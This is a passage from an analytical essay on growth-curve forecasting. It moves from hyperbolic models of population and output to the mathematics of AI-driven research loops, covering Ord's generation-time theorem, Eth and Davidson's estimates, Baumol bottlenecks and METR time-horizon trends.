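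He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. This combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. Both figures are personal judgements. For the first, he had estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2080, which ranged from about 15%, in his own earlier work, to about 70%, in a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In the second, he allowed for regulation, slow physical experiments and tasks that resist automation. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as population growth declined.

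Economists were more sceptical. In the survey Davidson used, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He objected that the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not asked about unlikely outcomes. The experts might have rejected his scenario even if someone had described it.

### One hyperbola or several eras

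In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel doubted both the historical curve and its explanation. When he fitted a growth equation to the population estimates up to 1700, the exponent on population came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean exponential growth. He also argued that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention before industrialization. Farmers also cleared new land, acquired more draught animals and adopted crops from elsewhere, and growth from these sources need not rise with the number of inventors.

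Christiano replied with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced a 13,000-fold rise over the previous ten thousand years. Roodman's starting figure and Maddison's estimate for the year 1 imply a rise of less than sixtyfold, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is much closer to the estimates. Much of the case for acceleration before 1500 depends on whether one ancient population figure is wrong by a factor of about two.

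The main alternative to a single curve came from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described world output since two million BCE as a combination of three exponential modes, hunting, farming and industry, with output doubling much faster in each new mode. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had inferred early incomes from population growth, so the data behind his separate eras are as weak as those behind the hyperbola.

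Hanson's alternative also allows for much faster growth. In his 2000 revision, he calculated that if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, a new era could begin within a century, with output doubling every two weeks or less. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that continuing the sequence also leads to a singularity, since each era would be shorter and faster than the last. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but knew of no simple equations that would produce them. Hanson's projection is weaker evidence about the future than either of the competing models because it extrapolates from only two transitions.

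### The curve and the mechanism

Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, considered whether the AI argument would survive if the historical curve turned out to be wrong. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he concluded that the theoretical case would stand but be somewhat less solid. This seems right for the curve. The argument needs AI workers that people can build with economic output, and research that responds strongly enough to their number, and neither condition requires smooth acceleration since 10,000 BCE. Only forecasts such as 2043 and 2047 depend on the curve, and they cannot show when AI will restore the loop, because the model behind them assumes that the loop never broke.

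Garfinkel's doubts about invention matter more, because they concern the model's mechanism. If cleared land and borrowed crops drove most early growth, then history provides little evidence that larger populations speed up technological progress. The remaining evidence would be Kremer's comparison of isolated regions and modern data on research. The modern data show that more researchers produce more ideas, but with steeply diminishing returns.

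The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a different criticism, calling Davidson's result a trivial consequence of a sharp threshold. If output depends only on capital raised to a power slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, but if the power is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. Steady growth has the same problem, because most such models produce it only if a parameter has exactly the right value. When technology also improves, the outcome need not be close to the threshold, as the example with p equal to 7 shows. But the criticism does identify the decisive assumption that AI can replace all labour, since labour otherwise remains in the equation.

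Roodman and Davidson came to put less weight on extrapolation. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman combined a conventional forecast of stagnation with a small chance of extreme outcomes. Davidson found it harder than he expected to explain steady growth without special assumptions, which made him more open to both slowdown and acceleration. He was about 75% confident that a growing population explains the steady growth of the past century. Roodman reposted his technical paper in May 2026 with its June 2020 date and median of 2047 unchanged. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now warns readers that some of the content of Roodman's essay and Davidson's report may be outdated.

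## Singularity dates and models of AI improving AI, 2018 to 2026

Roodman and Davidson asked when growth in output might explode. Korotayev came to AI through a different debate, about a "technological singularity" at which progress would become too fast for people to follow. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he looked for a mathematical singularity in lists of the most important events since our galaxy formed.

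### From events to a date

The first list appears in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Raymond Kurzweil, who took it from a paper by Theodore Modis. It begins with the formation of the galaxy and ends with the decoding of DNA. Kurzweil had plotted the time from each event to the next. Korotayev followed the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and turned these gaps into a rate: if the next event comes after 1,000 years, the rate is 1/1,000 of an event per year. He then looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit. With y for the rate, he found

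y = 2.054/(2029 − t).

This hyperbola had an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for an exponential curve, though Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev's formula gives a rate of about one major change per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. Panov had compiled his own list from different sources, without knowing of Modis's. Panov's list runs from the first life on Earth to the information revolution, and the curve that best fits it has a singularity in 2027.

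Under the formula, the gap after each event is 1/y, or about 49% of the time left until 2029, so each event falls roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. Any list that becomes steadily sparser towards the distant past will produce such a curve. People who choose milestones know recent history in more detail, so a scholar making a list in 1500 might well have found a singularity soon after 1500. Panov worked independently of Modis, but the problem remains because both looked back from the same point in time.

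The high R² is also weak evidence that the date is precise. Moving the singularity by ten years changes the time from 1800 to the singularity by about 4%, and the time from a billion years ago by practically nothing. The date therefore depends on the last few events in the list, while most of the high R² comes from events in the billions of years before them.

### Two readings of the same date

Korotayev saw no reason to expect technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude around 2029. He thought the date more likely marked an inflection point, after which global evolution would slow down over the long term. World population growth had already slowed in this way when it departed from its own hyperbolic curve. Korotayev (2025), a reprint in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, repeats this conclusion word for word.

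Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev use the date differently in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, published the same year. They put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, because these years "surprisingly coincide" with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect the mechanism of human evolution to change, and describe the following 15 to 20 years as a "bifurcation time" in which several paths are open. They think a symbiosis of humans and AI would keep humanity on a progressive path. Their references include Korotayev's re-analysis, his 2005 population model and Kremer's article.

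The two views are compatible as forecasts, since AI could reach human level by 2029 and major changes could still become less frequent afterwards. But the 2018 reading undermines the reasoning of the 2025 article. If the date only shows when a curve must stop describing the world, it is not evidence of which technology will exist by then.

A coincidence of dates supports a forecast only if it would have been less likely had the forecast been wrong. Korotayev's curves are fitted to events up to the twentieth century, so they would give 2027 and 2029 whether or not AI reached human level in those years. The population loop is the most obvious mechanism that could connect the curves to AI, but it had stopped operating decades earlier. Korotayev's earlier models had also given dates as far apart as 2005 and about 2040, so there were many dates to choose from. Human-level AI by 2029 is a serious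 possibility because of what AI systems can already do, and the coincidence adds almost nothing to the evidence for it.

### What happened by 13 November 2026

The world had about 8.3 billion people on the day named in the 1960 forecast, which has now passed. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses United Nations projections of 8.23 billion people for 2025 and growth of about 0.88% a year, less than half the rate of the 1960s. The 1960 formula gives a population of 179 billion for one year before its singularity. The forecast's margin of error of five and a half years extends to 2032, but at the current growth rate the population would take almost 80 years to double.

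In the *Newsweek* article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quoted the historian Alan MacEachern, who said that the equation began to lose its accuracy around 1993. Consistent with this, the formula gives 5.5 billion for 1993, close to the real population, but 6.9 billion for the start of 2000, when there were just over 6 billion people. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

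Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks such criticism misses the paper's purpose. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argued that von Foerster wanted to show how badly past data predict a system that can regulate itself, so the forecast's failure was part of the argument. The same warning applies to projecting the curve onto AI.

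Some researchers have nevertheless applied population curves to machines. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) proposed the human population curve, including its reversal in the past six decades, as a model for the growth of AI. Zaccone and colleagues adapted a population equation to humanoid robots.

### AI research as a loop

More recent models of an "intelligence explosion" leave out most of the economy and consider only AI systems that improve AI. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes the usual version. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites Kremer but not Korotayev, and begins with a research equation of the same form as Kremer's general one:

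dA/dt = cL^λ·A^(1−β).

A is how efficiently AI uses computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent 1 − β replaces φ, so the larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a system becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is therefore L = CA, where C here stands for computing power. Substituting this into the research equation and keeping C fixed gives

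dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β,

where k combines the constants. The exponent r does the same job as p in the economic model above. If λ is larger than β, r exceeds 1, and the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of research.

Suppose that efficiency first doubles in one year. If r is 1.5, the second doubling takes 0.71 years, the third takes half a year, and the doubling times keep shrinking so that efficiency becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. This curve is quadratic-hyperbolic, like the one Korotayev fitted to world output. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. A thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, takes 3.3 years when r is 1.5, 10 years when r is 1, and about 75 years when r is 0.5.

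Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated which side of the threshold AI research is on in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, had grown. If A grows at a constant percentage rate, then by the research equation L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so software improves λ/β times as fast as research effort grows. A ratio above 1 means that λ exceeds β, so r exceeds 1.

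Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so fully automated AI research would accelerate. Their ratio differs from Ord's r, although both have a threshold of 1. For example, if the ratio is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and r is only 1.2. The estimate is uncertain because AI researchers had increasing computing power for experiments. If that extra power caused part of the progress, comparing software improvement with the number of researchers overstates how strong the feedback loop would be on a fixed stock of chips.

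In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These outcomes are much more modest than an infinite A. A year of progress here means what better software and more computing power have recently achieved together in a year, while the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone.

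### Why generation time matters

Ord objects that equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous. In reality, someone has to design and train a new AI system before it can help to build the next one. Every round of the loop therefore has a generation time, and he proves that A reaches a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
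2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

To prove this, suppose first that the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. Then only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays bounded. If the lengths have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level by then.

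The first condition is hard to meet. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds finish within a year, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only a fixed amount. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, or if they all take the same time, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A.

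It does not rule out extremely fast growth. The following figures use the example with r at 1.5 and the same value of k, but let A rise only at the end of each round:

| Length of a round | Time until A has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | 3.3 years |
| Three months | 4.5 years |
| One year | 7 years |

If each round takes three months, the infinite value disappears, but the thousandfold improvement comes only a little over a year later. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any singularity. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

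He expects generation times to shrink at first and then reach a floor. Better software around an existing model can take seconds to produce, a new training run takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the process and would soon run out. If each round still improved A by the same percentage once generation times stopped shrinking, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before, until A approached some upper limit.

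In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly, as if generation time were zero. People take about two decades to grow up, so by Ord's theorem human population could never have reached a singularity. Limits on human reproduction would have ended hyperbolic growth even earlier. If women had an average of six surviving children and a generation lasted 25 years, population would triple every 25 years, or grow about 4.5% a year. Growth on the 1960 curve exceeds that rate from about 2004. By then, the demographic transition had already taken population off the curve.

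The theorem also applies to the yearly steps of Korotayev and Malkov's simulation. With their published constant, the simulated population doubles within a year once it reaches about 90 billion. It triples the next year and grows 7-fold and then 43-fold in the following two years, but it is always finite, so only the continuous equations have a singularity. The yearly steps make little difference to the fit up to 1973, because at 4 billion people the simulated population grows by only about 4% a year and stays close to the continuous curve.

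### Bottlenecks

A fast research loop does not necessarily make the whole economy grow fast. Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, bases his main theoretical objection on Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of sectors with rapidly rising productivity to make up a shrinking share of the economy. For example, a sector that grows by 50% a year and accounts for 10% of output adds five percentage points to total growth. If its products become so cheap that its share falls to 2%, it adds only one point at the same growth rate, and total growth then depends mostly on sectors that have hardly changed.

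The usual reply is that AI could also speed up the slow sectors. If they are slow because they depend on human labour, AI that replaces all labour would remove the cause, which is why Davidson's argument requires complete automation. The other limits Davidson allowed for, such as regulation and slow experiments, would remain. Kapeliushnikov's objection is therefore strong while important tasks still need people, and weaker afterwards.

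Eth and Davidson discuss two bottlenecks in AI research. A fixed amount of computing power limits the number of experiments, and each new system may take months to train. They reply that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so each round of AI improving AI could keep getting shorter. Ord accepts that this would work in principle, but expects training time to reach a minimum. Eth and Davidson's reply is a convincing argument for a period of acceleration, but not for acceleration without limit.

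Kapeliushnikov also argues that if an economic singularity were near, its first signs would already be visible in unusual macroeconomic data. He concludes that explosive growth will not come soon, if at all. But total output can be a late indicator. If an activity makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and less than one point in the fourth. Direct measurements of AI may therefore show an acceleration years before output does.

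### Evidence of acceleration

One such measurement is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The older data in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) showed it doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by then public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

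A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase every year. World output grows far more slowly. In its *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, far below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

AI progress has become faster than exponential on METR's measure. That alone doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement, since companies have also spent more on chips and researchers. Ord adds that a rising growth rate is not a sign of a coming singularity. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on is still finite at every date.

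Ord also considers time horizons a poor test, because they resemble the average time a machine runs before it fails. As a system approaches perfect reliability on one kind of task, its time horizon can go to infinity while its other abilities remain limited. Time horizons also do not measure how long a round of the research loop takes. He therefore suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning after it.
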